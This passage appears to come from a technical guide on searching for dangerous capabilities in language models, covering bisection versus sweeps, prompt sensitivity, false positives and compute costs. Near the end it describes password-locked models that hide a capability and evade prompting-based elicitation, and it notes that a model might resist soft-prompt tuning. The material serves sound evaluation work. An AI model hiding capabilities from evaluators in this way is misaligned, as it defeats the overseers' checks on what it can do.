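When runs vary this much, a size threshold can mean the smallest size at which any run succeeds or the smallest at which most do. On an addition task, Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs appeared suddenly at a certain size but became the most common outcome only in larger models. For a dangerous capability, the size at which any run succeeds is the more cautious choice, but finding it takes many runs. If 10% of runs at a given size succeed, five runs will all fail 59% of the time.

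A single training run of a larger model can also score much worse than a typical smaller model. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on a test that separated the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

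It is hard to know how far this applies to full-size language models, because training one 80 times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two trained Qwen2.5 models, reset their final attention and output layers to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Over 80 repeats, the 0.5B model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5B model consistently scored around 25% or more. Since most of each model stayed the same, the experiment probably understates how much complete training runs can differ.

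### Selecting questions that fit the expected pattern

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, treat reversals as a fault in the questions. They tested eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 235B, on six text benchmarks. They kept a question only if every model below a certain size got it wrong and every model from that size upwards got it right. That size sets the question's difficulty level. An evaluator can then place a new model on the Qwen3 scale by testing it on a few questions from each level.

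Hu and colleagues tried the method on two outside models, and it placed both between the expected Qwen3 sizes in all 100 trials. The placement of LLaMA3-8B is weak evidence, because its reference score (53.90) was almost identical to that of its upper neighbour, Qwen3-1.7B (54.01).

The selection discards every question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. Hu and colleagues call these questions abnormal and argue that a more capable model shouldn't fail where a less capable one succeeds, so the smaller model has probably memorised the answer from its training data. Abnormal questions make up 65.85% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 13.16% of GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

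Guessing is a simpler explanation for much of the GPQA figure. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If all eight models guess independently, the chance that their answers happen to fit the required pattern is

0.75⁸ + 0.75⁷ × 0.25 + … + 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.15

The method would therefore label about 85% of such questions abnormal even if no model had seen any of them before. GSM8K asks for a number, which is much harder to guess, and has far fewer abnormal questions. Guessing can't explain all the abnormal questions, since MATH also asks for written answers and 41.94% of its questions are abnormal. But memorisation is an odd explanation for why a small model succeeds where a larger one fails, because the larger model can memorise more, and McKenzie and colleagues found signs that larger models rely more on memorised text.

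Whatever the cause, Qwen3's scores on the remaining questions can only rise with size. An evaluator who used those scores to check whether bisection is safe would find no reversals, because Hu and colleagues had already removed the questions that produced them. Reversals do occur on the full GPQA benchmark. The developer reports 44.44% for Qwen3-8B, 39.90% for the 14B model and 43.94% for the 30B-A3B model. With a pass mark of 42%, the first crossing is at 8B and the stable threshold is at 30B-A3B.

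Discarding reversals may be reasonable for ranking models, but it removes the questions that matter most in a search for the smallest capable model. Asking each model the same question several times would be a better filter. It would help distinguish a real advantage for the smaller model from a lucky guess, which would rarely repeat.

### Using the same prompt for every size

A larger model can also do worse because the prompt suits it badly. Wei and colleagues looked at four tasks on which PaLM's performance was still falling as the model grew. When they added a single solved example to the prompt, the performance curve became U-shaped on three of the tasks and flat on the fourth.

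Saxena and colleagues had told their models to answer directly, for instance with only the letter of the correct option. They then repeated all 375 cases with an instruction to think step by step. The median Net fell from 8 to 0. Only 96 cases still met the threshold of 5, and in 101 the larger model was now ahead by at least 5. Some of this change would probably have appeared in any rerun, because they had selected the cases for high Net. The smaller models also lost 3.9 points of accuracy on average, while the larger ones gained 5.2.

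Asking for shorter answers can have a similar effect. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 text models on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim suspected that the large models made errors by writing too much, so he gave those 115 problems to seven models with a strict word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics.

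| | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Word limit | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

On the GSM8K problems, the small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing the large models by 7.7. The order also reversed on a set of science and mathematics questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

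These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Hakim picked the 115 problems because the large models had done badly on them, so their scores were likely to rise with a new prompt by chance alone. By the same reasoning, the small models' scores should have fallen, but they fell by only 3.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 26-point gain. Hakim also chose the large models for the retest partly because they tended to write too much, and he calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four large models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below his cut-off for a large model. The study also mixes models from different developers, so size isn't the only difference between the groups.

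Larger models gained from longer reasoning in one study and from shorter answers in the other, so a single prompt is unlikely to be fair to every size. An evaluator comparing sizes needs to try several prompts on each model, with equal effort, and compare the best results. Otherwise the 8B model in a family may appear to lack a capability only because the evaluator wrote the prompt while testing the 2B model.

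## What exhaustive and random sweeps detect, and what they cost

Bisection needs few tests because each result rules out a whole range of settings, but this is safe only if the response curve is monotone. A sweep doesn't need that assumption. It finds a success window whenever one of its tests falls inside, so its reliability depends on the window's width and the number and spacing of the tests.

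### Four ways to sweep 64 prompt lengths

An exhaustive sweep tests every setting. An evenly spaced sweep tests settings at equal intervals, such as every fourth one. A geometrically spaced sweep multiplies the setting by a constant at each step, as Nordby did with soft prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens, plus a control with none. A random sweep picks settings at random, either independently, so a setting can repeat, or without repeats.

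Suppose a behaviour appears at only four consecutive lengths between 1 and 64 tokens, and the evaluator doesn't know which four. Assume for now that every test gives the right result.

| Sweep | Lengths tested | Tests | Chance of finding the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1, 2, 3, …, 64 | 64 | 100% |
| Evenly spaced | 4, 8, 12, …, 64 | 16 | 100% |
| Geometrically spaced | 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 | 5 | 15% |
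| Random, without repeats | any 16 | 16 | 69% |
| Random, independent | any 16 | 16 | 64% |

The geometric figure assumes that all 61 possible positions of the window are equally likely. The other figures hold wherever the window is.

The evenly spaced sweep can't miss a window at least four lengths wide, because any four consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 4. If 12 fails and 16 passes, the window could start at 13, 14, 15 or 16. Two more tests find the first crossing, one at 14 and then one at 13 or 15. Bisection is safe here because, with an unbroken window that includes 16 but not 12, the results change from failure to success only once between 12 and 16. The evaluator finds the first crossing with 18 tests instead of 64, but only the exhaustive sweep can rule out windows narrower than four lengths.

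The geometric sweep finds the window in only 9 of the 61 positions. It tests no prompt length between 16 and 64 tokens, so it would miss even a behaviour that appears at all 47 lengths in between. Doubling the length at each step, from 1 to 64, takes seven tests and raises the chance of finding a four-length window to 28%.

Geometric spacing makes more sense if windows get wider as prompts get longer. A sweep that multiplies the length by *r* at each step finds every window whose last length is at least *r* times its first. Going from 1 token to 2 plausibly changes more than going from 61 to 62, but there seem to be no published measurements of how wide success windows usually are.

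### How many random draws are enough

Let *w* be the fraction of settings inside the window. One draw misses with probability 1 − *w*, so *m* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *w*)^*m*, and

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *w*)^*m*

With 4 passing lengths out of 64, *w* is 1/16. If lengths can repeat, a 95% chance of a hit requires *m* to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(15/16) = 46.4, or 47 tests. Without repeats, 33 tests are enough, because each miss removes a failing length from the pool. Guaranteeing a hit takes 61 tests, since the first 60 could all miss.

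When a window covers a small fraction *w* of the range, random sampling takes about 3/*w* independent draws to have a 95% chance of hitting it. An evenly spaced sweep is certain to hit it with about a third as many tests. An evaluator who is varying only the prompt length, and who knows the narrowest window she needs to detect, should therefore space her tests evenly.

A random sweep is easier to extend or cut short than an evenly spaced one. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, studied how to choose hyperparameters, the values a researcher sets before training, such as the learning rate. They point out that a researcher can add random draws later, or ignore those lost to a computer failure, and still have a valid random sample. By contrast, an evenly spaced sweep that runs in ascending order and stops halfway has tested nothing above 32 tokens.

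Random draws also protect against a sweep's regular spacing happening to match a pattern in the results. In the coin-flip example from *Why is prompting hard?*, prompts with 1, 3 and 5 flips passed and prompts with 0, 2 and 4 flips failed. If that pattern continued up to 64 flips, all 16 tests in a sweep over the multiples of 4 would fail, even though half of all lengths pass. Five independent random draws would find at least one passing length 97% of the time.

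### Why certainty takes at least 16 tests

No choice of lengths can guarantee a hit with fewer than 16 tests. The 64 lengths divide into 16 blocks of four (1–4, 5–8, and so on up to 61–64), and each test falls in only one block. After 15 tests, at least one block is untested, and the window could be exactly that block. In general, with *N* settings and a window of *W*, guaranteeing a hit takes at least *N*/*W* tests, rounded down. Testing every *W*th setting reaches this minimum.

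The bound also applies to searches that choose each test from earlier results. As long as every test fails, the lengths such a search will try are fixed in advance. If its first 15 tests all fail, the untouched block may still hold the window. Bisection uses only eight tests, so it can't guarantee a hit.

This argument assumes that a failure gives no information about neighbouring lengths. If the evaluator keeps the scores, a near miss at 12 tokens might lead her to try 13 next. Using earlier scores to choose the next length can reduce the number of tests, provided that scores rise near a window. For a behaviour that appears suddenly, such as the exact reproduction of a sentence, this works only if the score measures partial progress.

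The number of tests needed to guarantee finding a window is inversely proportional to the window's width. A window eight lengths wide requires eight tests, while a window of a single length requires testing all 64 lengths. When an evenly spaced sweep finds nothing, the evaluator can conclude only that no window at least as wide as the spacing exists, given her optimiser and pass mark.

### A random starting point

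If the evaluator can run only eight tests and chooses lengths 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 64, she will always find a window at 13–16 and never find one at 1–4. She can remove this dependence on position by choosing her first length at random from 1 to 8 and then adding eight each time. Any window of four lengths contains a tested length for four of the eight possible starting points, so she has a 50% chance of finding it wherever it lies. With eight lengths drawn at random without repeats, her chance is only 42%.

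Both methods put an average of 8 × 4/64, or 0.5, tests inside the window. The evenly spaced tests are too far apart for two to land in it, so one lands in it half the time. Random draws sometimes land in it more than once, which doesn't help detection, so they find the window less than half the time.

No method guarantees more than a 50% chance of finding the window with eight tests. Eight tests cover at most 8 of the 16 blocks, so the chance that a block is tested, averaged over all 16, is at most 50%. At least one block therefore has a 50% chance or less of being tested, and the window may be in that block.

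### Varying several things at once

The length and position of a soft prompt, the learning rate and the number of training steps can all affect the result. A grid tests every combination of the chosen values, so *k* values for each of *d* quantities take *k*^*d* tests. With four values each, three quantities take 64 tests and six take 4,096. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares a grid of 60 tests over six quantities, which has room for only about two values of each, with 60 random draws, which try 60 different values of each.

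Bergstra and Bengio base their case for random search on low effective dimension, meaning that only a few of the quantities make much difference. In their example, nine tests vary two quantities, one of which hardly matters. A three-by-three grid tries only three values of the important quantity, repeating each with three values of the unimportant one, while nine random draws try nine values of the important quantity. Researchers could design a better grid if they knew which quantity mattered, but they usually don't know.

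In "Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" (2012), Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight image-classification data sets, with seven hyperparameters to choose. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. A statistical analysis of the results suggested that one to four hyperparameters mattered on each data set, always including the learning rate, and that the others varied.

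Random search did less well against searches guided by people. For a more complicated network with up to 32 hyperparameters, earlier researchers had combined small grids with their own judgement, using an average of 41 trials. A random search of 128 trials found a better model on one data set, a comparable model on four and a worse model on three.

These experiments looked for a good model, not for the smallest setting that works. Random draws don't always help find a threshold. Suppose an evaluator has 64 prompt lengths and four learning rates to choose from, and can run only 64 tests. Four of the 256 combinations work, and they could be either a single length at all four rates or four neighbouring lengths at one rate. The chances of finding the single length are calculated as if it were equally likely to be any of the 64.

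| Choice of 64 tests | One length, any rate | Four lengths, one rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 16 lengths and 4 rates | 25% | 100% |
| Every length once, each at a random rate | 100% | 68% |
| Independent random draws | 63% | 63% |

The grid is best when both quantities matter, but it wastes tests when only the length does. Independent draws do equally well in both cases because their chance of finding a combination that works depends only on the fraction of combinations that do. Testing every length once is a good compromise when the evaluator suspects that the rate matters little. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar method, Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each quantity's range into as many slices as there are tests and places exactly one test in each slice.

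It is less clear whether such designs beat random draws. Bergstra and Bengio simulated searches for a target that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Random draws need 299 trials for a 95% chance of hitting such a target. Latin hypercubes did no better than random draws, Sobol sequences, which scatter points evenly by a fixed rule, did better by a few percentage points, and most grids did worst. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review, reports no significant advantage for the more even designs, but *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* cites deep-learning experiments in which they consistently beat random search.

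Plain random draws can leave large gaps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* considers three quantities and cuts the range of each in half, which gives eight regions. A grid covers all eight with eight tests. The monograph puts the chance that eight random draws do the same at 3/32, but its own formula gives 0.24%, or about once in 400 attempts. (The 3/32 is correct for two quantities, four regions and four draws.)

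Gaps are a particular problem when the choices have no order, such as the position of a soft prompt. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) warns that random search may never try the best option in such cases. With six possible positions, eight random draws miss any given one 23% of the time. Trying every position and drawing only the other quantities at random easily avoids this. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* also describes random search as harder to interpret and reproduce than a grid. Publishing the list of draws solves the reproducibility problem.

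### Estimating scores across 100 prompt templates

Written prompts can't be spaced evenly, because different wordings have no natural order, but an evaluator may still want to know how a model performs across a large pool of them. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which tests a model on a small share of the combinations of question and template (the fixed wording around each question) and estimates its performance on the rest.

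In its simplest form, PromptEval uses the Rasch model, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does, but θ measures how well a template works instead of how able a model is. β is still the difficulty of the question. The method spreads its tests evenly over templates and questions, fits θ and β to the results, and predicts the chance of a correct answer for each untested combination. A template's estimated score is its average over all questions, using actual results for the tested ones and predictions for the rest. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

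The output is a set of quantiles of the scores across templates. If the 95% quantile is 70, at least 95% of the templates score 70 or less. Maia Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve.

They tried the method on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 templates and 15 open models. They report accurate quantile estimates from as many tests as it takes to run two templates in full. With 200 tests per subject, fewer than a full run of one template, the better versions of the method estimated the median well. The extreme quantiles needed more tests.

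In one experiment, researchers wrote 100 different prompts for GPT-4o mini, which judged answers from four models against a reference model's answers. They used 1,600 of the 80,500 possible judgements. The best version of PromptEval had an average quantile error of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 for averaging each prompt's judgements. Each prompt received only 16 judgements, so the simple averages scattered widely and exaggerated the differences between prompts. The experiment varied the judge's prompt, not the prompt of the model under test, so the errors could be different for a capability test.

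PromptEval is poorly suited to finding rare successes. If only one of 100 templates elicits a dangerous capability, the 95% quantile is close to zero even when PromptEval estimates it perfectly. With 200 tests, the working template is tested on only two questions, and the fitted model may pull that template's estimated score towards those of similar templates that don't work. An evaluator who wants the best prompt could use PromptEval to choose a few candidates and then test those in full. Maia Polo and colleagues tried a similar approach, repeatedly eliminating the templates that seemed weakest, and came closer to the best template than an earlier method did with the same number of tests.

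Their data also support trying several prompts on each model. Within a single MMLU subject, scores from the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points, and no group of templates did consistently well across models.

### False successes in a long sweep

A long sweep, like the running best, is likely to show a threshold where none exists. If no prompt length works and each of 64 tests independently has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the sweep will produce 3.2 false passes on average, and the chance of at least one is again 96%.

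If the evaluator uses the same questions at every length, the errors are probably not independent, and the chance will usually be lower. It can't be lower than 5%, the chance for a single test.

The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false pass at 5% or less, each of the 64 tests may have a false-positive rate of at most 0.05/64, or 0.078%. This works whether or not the errors are independent.

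The correction raises the pass mark. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average score of 25. For one test, a pass mark of 33 keeps the false-positive rate below 5%, but with the correction the pass mark has to be 40. A prompt that raises the model's true success rate to 38% would reach 33 about 87% of the time but 40 only about 38% of the time. This loss of sensitivity is serious in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a missed capability can do more harm than a false alarm.

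Retesting usually works better. The evaluator keeps the lower pass mark for the sweep, then tests every prompt that passed on new questions. If a prompt that passed by chance has a 5% chance of passing each retest, requiring one successful retest reduces the chance of a false success from 96% to 15%, and requiring two reduces it to less than 1%. If no prompt works, this adds only three or four tests on average to the original 64. The prompt with a true success rate of 38% passes all three tests 66% of the time, far more often than it passes one test with the corrected mark.

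The retest needs new questions, because selection inflated the scores of the soft prompts for Gemma-4-12B in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*. The largest reversal was on a set of industrial-defect images. The chosen prompt scored 13.7 on the images used for selection, compared with 2.8 without a soft prompt. On the full test set, it scored 3.7, compared with 6.6 without one.

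If a tuned prompt keeps passing on new questions, the model has the capability, even if a second tuning run with another random seed fails to find a passing prompt of the same length. The second run shows how easy such a prompt is to find.

The optimiser can also miss a prompt that works, which weakens the guarantee of the evenly spaced sweep. That sweep tests only one length inside a four-length window, so if the optimiser misses a working prompt 30% of the time, the sweep misses the window 30% of the time. Four tuning runs at each of the 16 lengths reduce this to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, if the failures are independent. Using the same 64 runs to test every length once also gives 0.8%, because four of them fall inside the window, and it is better for detection because it covers narrower windows too.

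### Compute for each prompt length

Each soft prompt length requires its own tuning run. Nordby reports how many steps and tokens he used to train a soft prompt on each task. The last two columns multiply his figures by the number of lengths in a sweep.

| Task | Training steps | Tokens per prompt | 16 lengths | 64 lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a string | 512 | 30 million | 0.48 billion | 1.9 billion |
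| Skipping tokens | 1,536 | 11 million | 0.18 billion | 0.72 billion |
| Undoing chat tuning | 2,048 | 15 million | 0.25 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Pathfinding | 2,048 | 43 million | 0.69 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Predicting chess moves | 4,096 | 28 million | 0.45 billion | 1.8 billion |

These counts are for one model and one seed, and a reliable sweep would need higher counts because Nordby stopped most runs before the loss had settled. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the same sweep on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 170 times as much compute as on his 410-million-parameter model.

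*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a median time of 2.0 hours over 226 tuning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on one graphics card. The fastest tenth took 7 minutes or less and the slowest tenth took 5.5 hours or more, with up to 15 hours for the data set with the most detailed images. These times exclude final scoring on the test set. At two hours per run, 16 lengths take 32 hours on one card and 64 lengths take 128 hours. With three seeds per length, the totals are 96 and 384 hours. The real totals could well be higher, because a few very long runs raise the average above the median.

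Grid sweeps multiply the running time. That study compared five non-zero prompt lengths, six positions and five kinds of starting vector, mostly changing one factor at a time. Testing all 150 combinations would take about 300 hours for a single data set.

An evaluator with many graphics cards may care more about waiting time than total computing time. She can run all 16 tests of an evenly spaced sweep at once and have the results in about two hours. Bisection over the same range needs only eight tests, but most of them depend on earlier results. Even if she runs the two ends and the first midpoint together, she has to run the other five midpoints one at a time, so the search takes about 12 hours.

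Stopping weak runs early can save compute. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* describes successive halving, in which many settings get a short training run and only the more promising ones continue. In a sweep over prompt lengths, comparing all runs after the same small number of steps may eliminate long prompts too soon, because they can need more training steps. Comparing each run with others that use prompts of similar length would reduce this bias.

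### Existing model sizes and new ones

Sweeping the sizes in an existing family takes comparatively little compute, because the models are already trained. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the compute needed for a test is roughly proportional to the model's size. In a family with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters, if testing the largest model takes 32 units of compute, testing the other five takes 31 in total. Skipping some of the smaller models therefore saves little, and there is rarely a good reason to do it.

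If an 8-billion-parameter model fails a test and a 16-billion-parameter model passes, the evaluator can only narrow the gap by training a new model between those sizes, say with 12 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the model takes about two. Training on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 100,000 times as much compute as running the model on a test of 30 million tokens.

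Even a thorough prompt search takes little compute compared with training the model. Tuning a soft prompt takes about four operations per parameter for each token, because gradients must pass back through the whole model even though its parameters don't change. A 16-length sweep with as many tokens as Nordby's pathfinding task would take about 1/2,000 of the training compute.

Training one new model might not settle the question either, because Zhao and colleagues found that small models of the same size could succeed or fail depending on the random seed. An evaluator might therefore need several training runs at 12 billion parameters. An outside evaluator usually can't afford even one, and has to report that the threshold is above 8 billion and no higher than 16 billion, assuming performance doesn't fall again in between. A developer can reduce the cost by training a series of much smaller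 models, but a threshold found in those may not apply to larger ones.

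## Designing and reporting a search for a dangerous capability

An evaluator who can't test every setting has to choose which ones to test, when to stop, and what to claim if the model passes in none of them. Deciding what to claim is the hardest part, because a search that finds a capability proves much more than one that doesn't.

### What a success and a failure prove

If a 12-token prompt gets a model to write a working exploit, and the same prompt works again on new software flaws, then the model has the capability and the first crossing is at 12 tokens or fewer. Results at other prompt lengths can't change either conclusion.

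If prompts of 16 different lengths all fail, the evaluator knows only that those 16 prompts failed. Other prompts of the same lengths might have worked, and so might prompts of the lengths she skipped. One example is enough to prove that some prompt works, but to prove that none does, she would have to rule out every length and every wording.

A success is also easier to check than a failure, because a second laboratory can rerun the 12-token prompt in a single test. Checking a failure requires repeating the whole search, and a better optimiser may overturn the result.

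### A mixed design for 64 prompt lengths

In the earlier example, a behaviour appears at 12 to 15 tokens and again from 40 to 64, and bisection returns 40 after eight tests. A mixed design that combines a sweep with a short bisection does better, finding the first crossing, 12, in five tests. The evaluator tests multiples of four in ascending order until one passes, then bisects between that length and the last failure. Here 4 and 8 fail, 12 passes, and the two midpoints, 10 and 11, fail.

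Like the evenly spaced sweep, the design assumes that every success window is at least four lengths wide. If narrower windows were possible, a 9-token prompt might work while 10- and 11-token prompts failed, and the search would still return 12.

When nothing passes, the evaluator has to test all 16 multiples of four. This table compares different spacings on the same example:

| Spacing | Result | Tests to reach it | Tests if no length passes | Narrowest window it can't miss |
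|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 1 length |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 32 | 2 lengths |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 16 | 4 lengths |
| 8 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 lengths |
| 16 | 40 | 7 | 4 | 16 lengths |

At a spacing of four, the search takes about ten tests on average if the model has a single window of length four that is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If the model has no window, the search always takes 16 tests, the fewest that can guarantee it won't miss a window of this length. A negative result, which a developer relies on to call a model safe, therefore takes the most tests.

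Ascending order is a poor choice if a release date might cut the search short. After eight failures, the evaluator would know nothing about windows that start above 32 tokens. If she tests the multiples of 8 first and then 4, 12, 20 and so on, eight failures rule out any window of eight or more lengths. However, an early pass may not belong to the first window, so she still has to test the shorter multiples of four to find the first crossing.

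### Testing whether the curve is monotone

Another approach is to check whether the response curve is monotone before trusting bisection. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in the form of testing whether a list of numbers is sorted. They call a list ε-far from sorted if at least a fraction ε of its entries would have to change to put it in order.

*Sublinear Algorithms* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) describes two simple checks that can easily miss a badly sorted list. The first compares random neighbours. It works poorly on 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because only one of the seven neighbouring pairs is out of order, even though half the entries would have to change to sort the list. The second compares random pairs from anywhere in the list. It works poorly on 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, where half the entries would again have to change but only 5 of the 45 pairs are out of order.

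*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) offers a better test of whether a list is sorted. It picks an entry at random and looks up its value by binary search. If the search doesn't find the entry, the list isn't sorted.

The test works because the entries that binary search can find are always in the right order. The searches for any two of them must diverge at some comparison, where one value is below the middle entry and the other is at or above it. If the list is ε-far from sorted, binary search can't find at least a fraction ε of its entries. With ε at 10%, 29 random picks have at least a 95% chance of including one of these entries.

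Suppose the test runs on the flaw-finding scores from the first example, which are 5, 12, 31, 64, 71, 42, 78 and 85 in order of prompt length. If it picks 42, it starts its search at the fourth score, 64. It moves left because 64 is too high, then right because 12 is too low, and ends at 31 without finding 42. A search for 71 also fails, after reading 64, 42 and 78. The other six searches succeed, so each random pick has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the dip at 32 tokens.

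With only eight lengths, a full sweep is simpler. Tests of this kind save work on long lists. Raskhodnikova presents a related test that compares specially chosen pairs of entries. It always accepts a sorted list and rejects an ε-far list with probability at least 2/3. It needs (4 log₂ *n*)/ε pairs, or about 800 for a million entries with ε at 10%. For 64 entries with ε at 25%, it needs 96 pairs, which is more work than reading the whole list.

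Pass/fail results are easier to check. Lecture notes from Boston University show that on the order of 1/ε random samples are enough, however long the list is, where ε is the fraction of results that would have to change to make the curve monotone. If at least 16 of the 64 results would have to change, some length must have at least eight passes at or below it and at least eight failures above it. Drawing one result from each group shows that the curve falls, and 14 random draws will include such a pair at least two times in three.

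A narrow window is much harder to detect. In the 64-length example, changing the four passes at 12 to 15 tokens to failures would make the curve monotone, so it is only 6.25% away from monotone. By the same reasoning as before, 57 random draws would be needed to guarantee a two-thirds chance of rejecting every curve at least that far away. An evenly spaced sweep of 16 lengths is certain to hit a four-length window.

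Passing a monotonicity check is therefore weak evidence that a curve has no narrow windows. If the curve fails, and the evaluator rules out noise by repeating the two conflicting tests, the failure is strong evidence that bisection isn't safe.

### When one more test is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that the next test finds a capability the evaluator would otherwise miss, *L* the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the test. She should run the test if

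*q* × *L* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a four-length success window, which is equally likely to contain any one of the 16 multiples of four. When a working prompt exists at the tested length, her optimiser finds it 70% of the time. The first test then has

*q* = 0.1 × 1/16 × 0.7 = 0.44%

If a miss would cost $1 million, the test is worth $4,375 on average. A test that costs $2,000, including staff time and delay, is therefore worth running.

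If the first test is worth running, so are the other 15, even if all the earlier ones fail. Each failure makes it less likely that a window exists, but also leaves fewer places where one could be. After 15 failures, the last untested multiple of four has a 0.47% chance of success, slightly more than the first test had.

After all 16 tests fail, the chance that a window exists is 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%. Repeating the test at one of the 16 lengths has only a 0.14% chance of finding the window, so the repeat is worth about $1,400 and the evaluator should stop. If the loss were $10 million instead of $1 million, she should repeat the whole sweep twice, for a total of 48 tests.

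The rule is very sensitive to guesses. With a loss of $1 million, an evaluator who puts the initial chance of a window at 4% would run no tests, and one who puts it at 5% would run 16. Neither is likely to have enough data to distinguish 4% from 5%. The rule can still show which assumptions a short search depends on. The loss *L* should include harm to everyone, not just to the developer, who would usually bear only part of it.

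### Short searches and full sweeps

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) note in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that leading developers typically give outside evaluators limited time before a release. They add that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had far fewer resources for testing OpenAI's o1 before release than its own example protocol recommended.

When the number of tests is limited, testing more prompt lengths leaves fewer tests for other tasks, tools and kinds of prompt. Bisection can take eight fewer tests than an evenly spaced sweep, and using those eight to vary the task, tool or kind of prompt may be more likely to uncover a capability than trying eight more prompt lengths.

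Broad trends also give some support to short searches. In Saxena and colleagues' data on vision-language models, the larger model did better in about three-quarters of comparisons. Most of Nordby's losses fell as his soft prompts got longer, though some rose at individual steps. Averages over many tasks tend to be smoother still, because a fall on one task can cancel out a rise on another.

A dangerous capability may depend on a single task. In the vision-language data, 19% of the curves for individual subtasks had at least one reversal between model sizes. When bisection skips a range where the model succeeds, nothing in its results shows the omission.

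A negative result from bisection is even weaker evidence. If the longest prompt fails, bisection stops after two tests, and two failures are far too little evidence to call a model safe. The longest prompt may also be the one the optimiser was least able to tune.

A short search is therefore a reasonable way to get an upper bound on the minimum prompt length when the evaluator knows that a long prompt works. A few extra tests below the length it returns can improve the bound. In the 64-length example, tests at 4, 8 and 12 would reveal the earlier window. To claim that a capability is absent, the evaluator needs a sweep, or a mixed design that becomes a full sweep when nothing passes.

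### Capabilities that depend on what the prompt says

Even a sweep of every length can fail if the prompt must contain particular words. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues trained language models to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit it without the password.

Varying the length of a random prompt would almost certainly fail to find the password. If the password has three tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible three-token strings. A random 64-token prompt has 62 places where the password could start, so its chance of containing the password is about 1 in 2 trillion.

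Hofstätter and colleagues compared several other methods. They trained some models simply to perform badly without the password, and trained others with a tougher technique based on circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden capability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state, didn't.

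On the harder test of writing computer code, only fine-tuning recovered the capability from the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who could only use prompts could have tested every length from 1 to 64 tokens and concluded that these models couldn't do the task. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where the evaluator has the necessary access, and their results suggest that combining methods also helps. But fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, so a success may need further checks before it counts as evidence of a hidden capability.

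Soft prompts may do better than written ones, because gradient descent can use the model's internal workings to find useful vectors. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide features of its implementation from soft prompts, which are tuned in the same way. But access to gradients doesn't guarantee a good search, and his own training runs were unstable even when the task was to repeat a short string. He also concedes that if a model could resist training, it might resist soft-prompt tuning too.

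A proposed contest would test how far evaluators can trust soft prompts. One team fine-tunes a model so that some input produces a chosen behaviour. Another team tries to bring out that behaviour with soft prompts, using several large ones and varying the training settings. If the soft prompts fail while the chosen input still works, evaluators have a strong reason not to rely on them when searching for dangerous capabilities. If the soft prompts consistently succeed, a failed soft-prompt search becomes better evidence that a capability is absent. Password-locked models would be a natural choice for the first round.

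An evaluator can measure how often her search misses by planting known behaviours in copies of the model, running the search without using the inputs that trigger them, and counting how many it finds. If it finds 14 of 20, the estimated miss rate is 30%. Even if it finds all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, because a search with that miss rate would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, so it helps to plant several kinds.

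### AISI's guidance on elicitation

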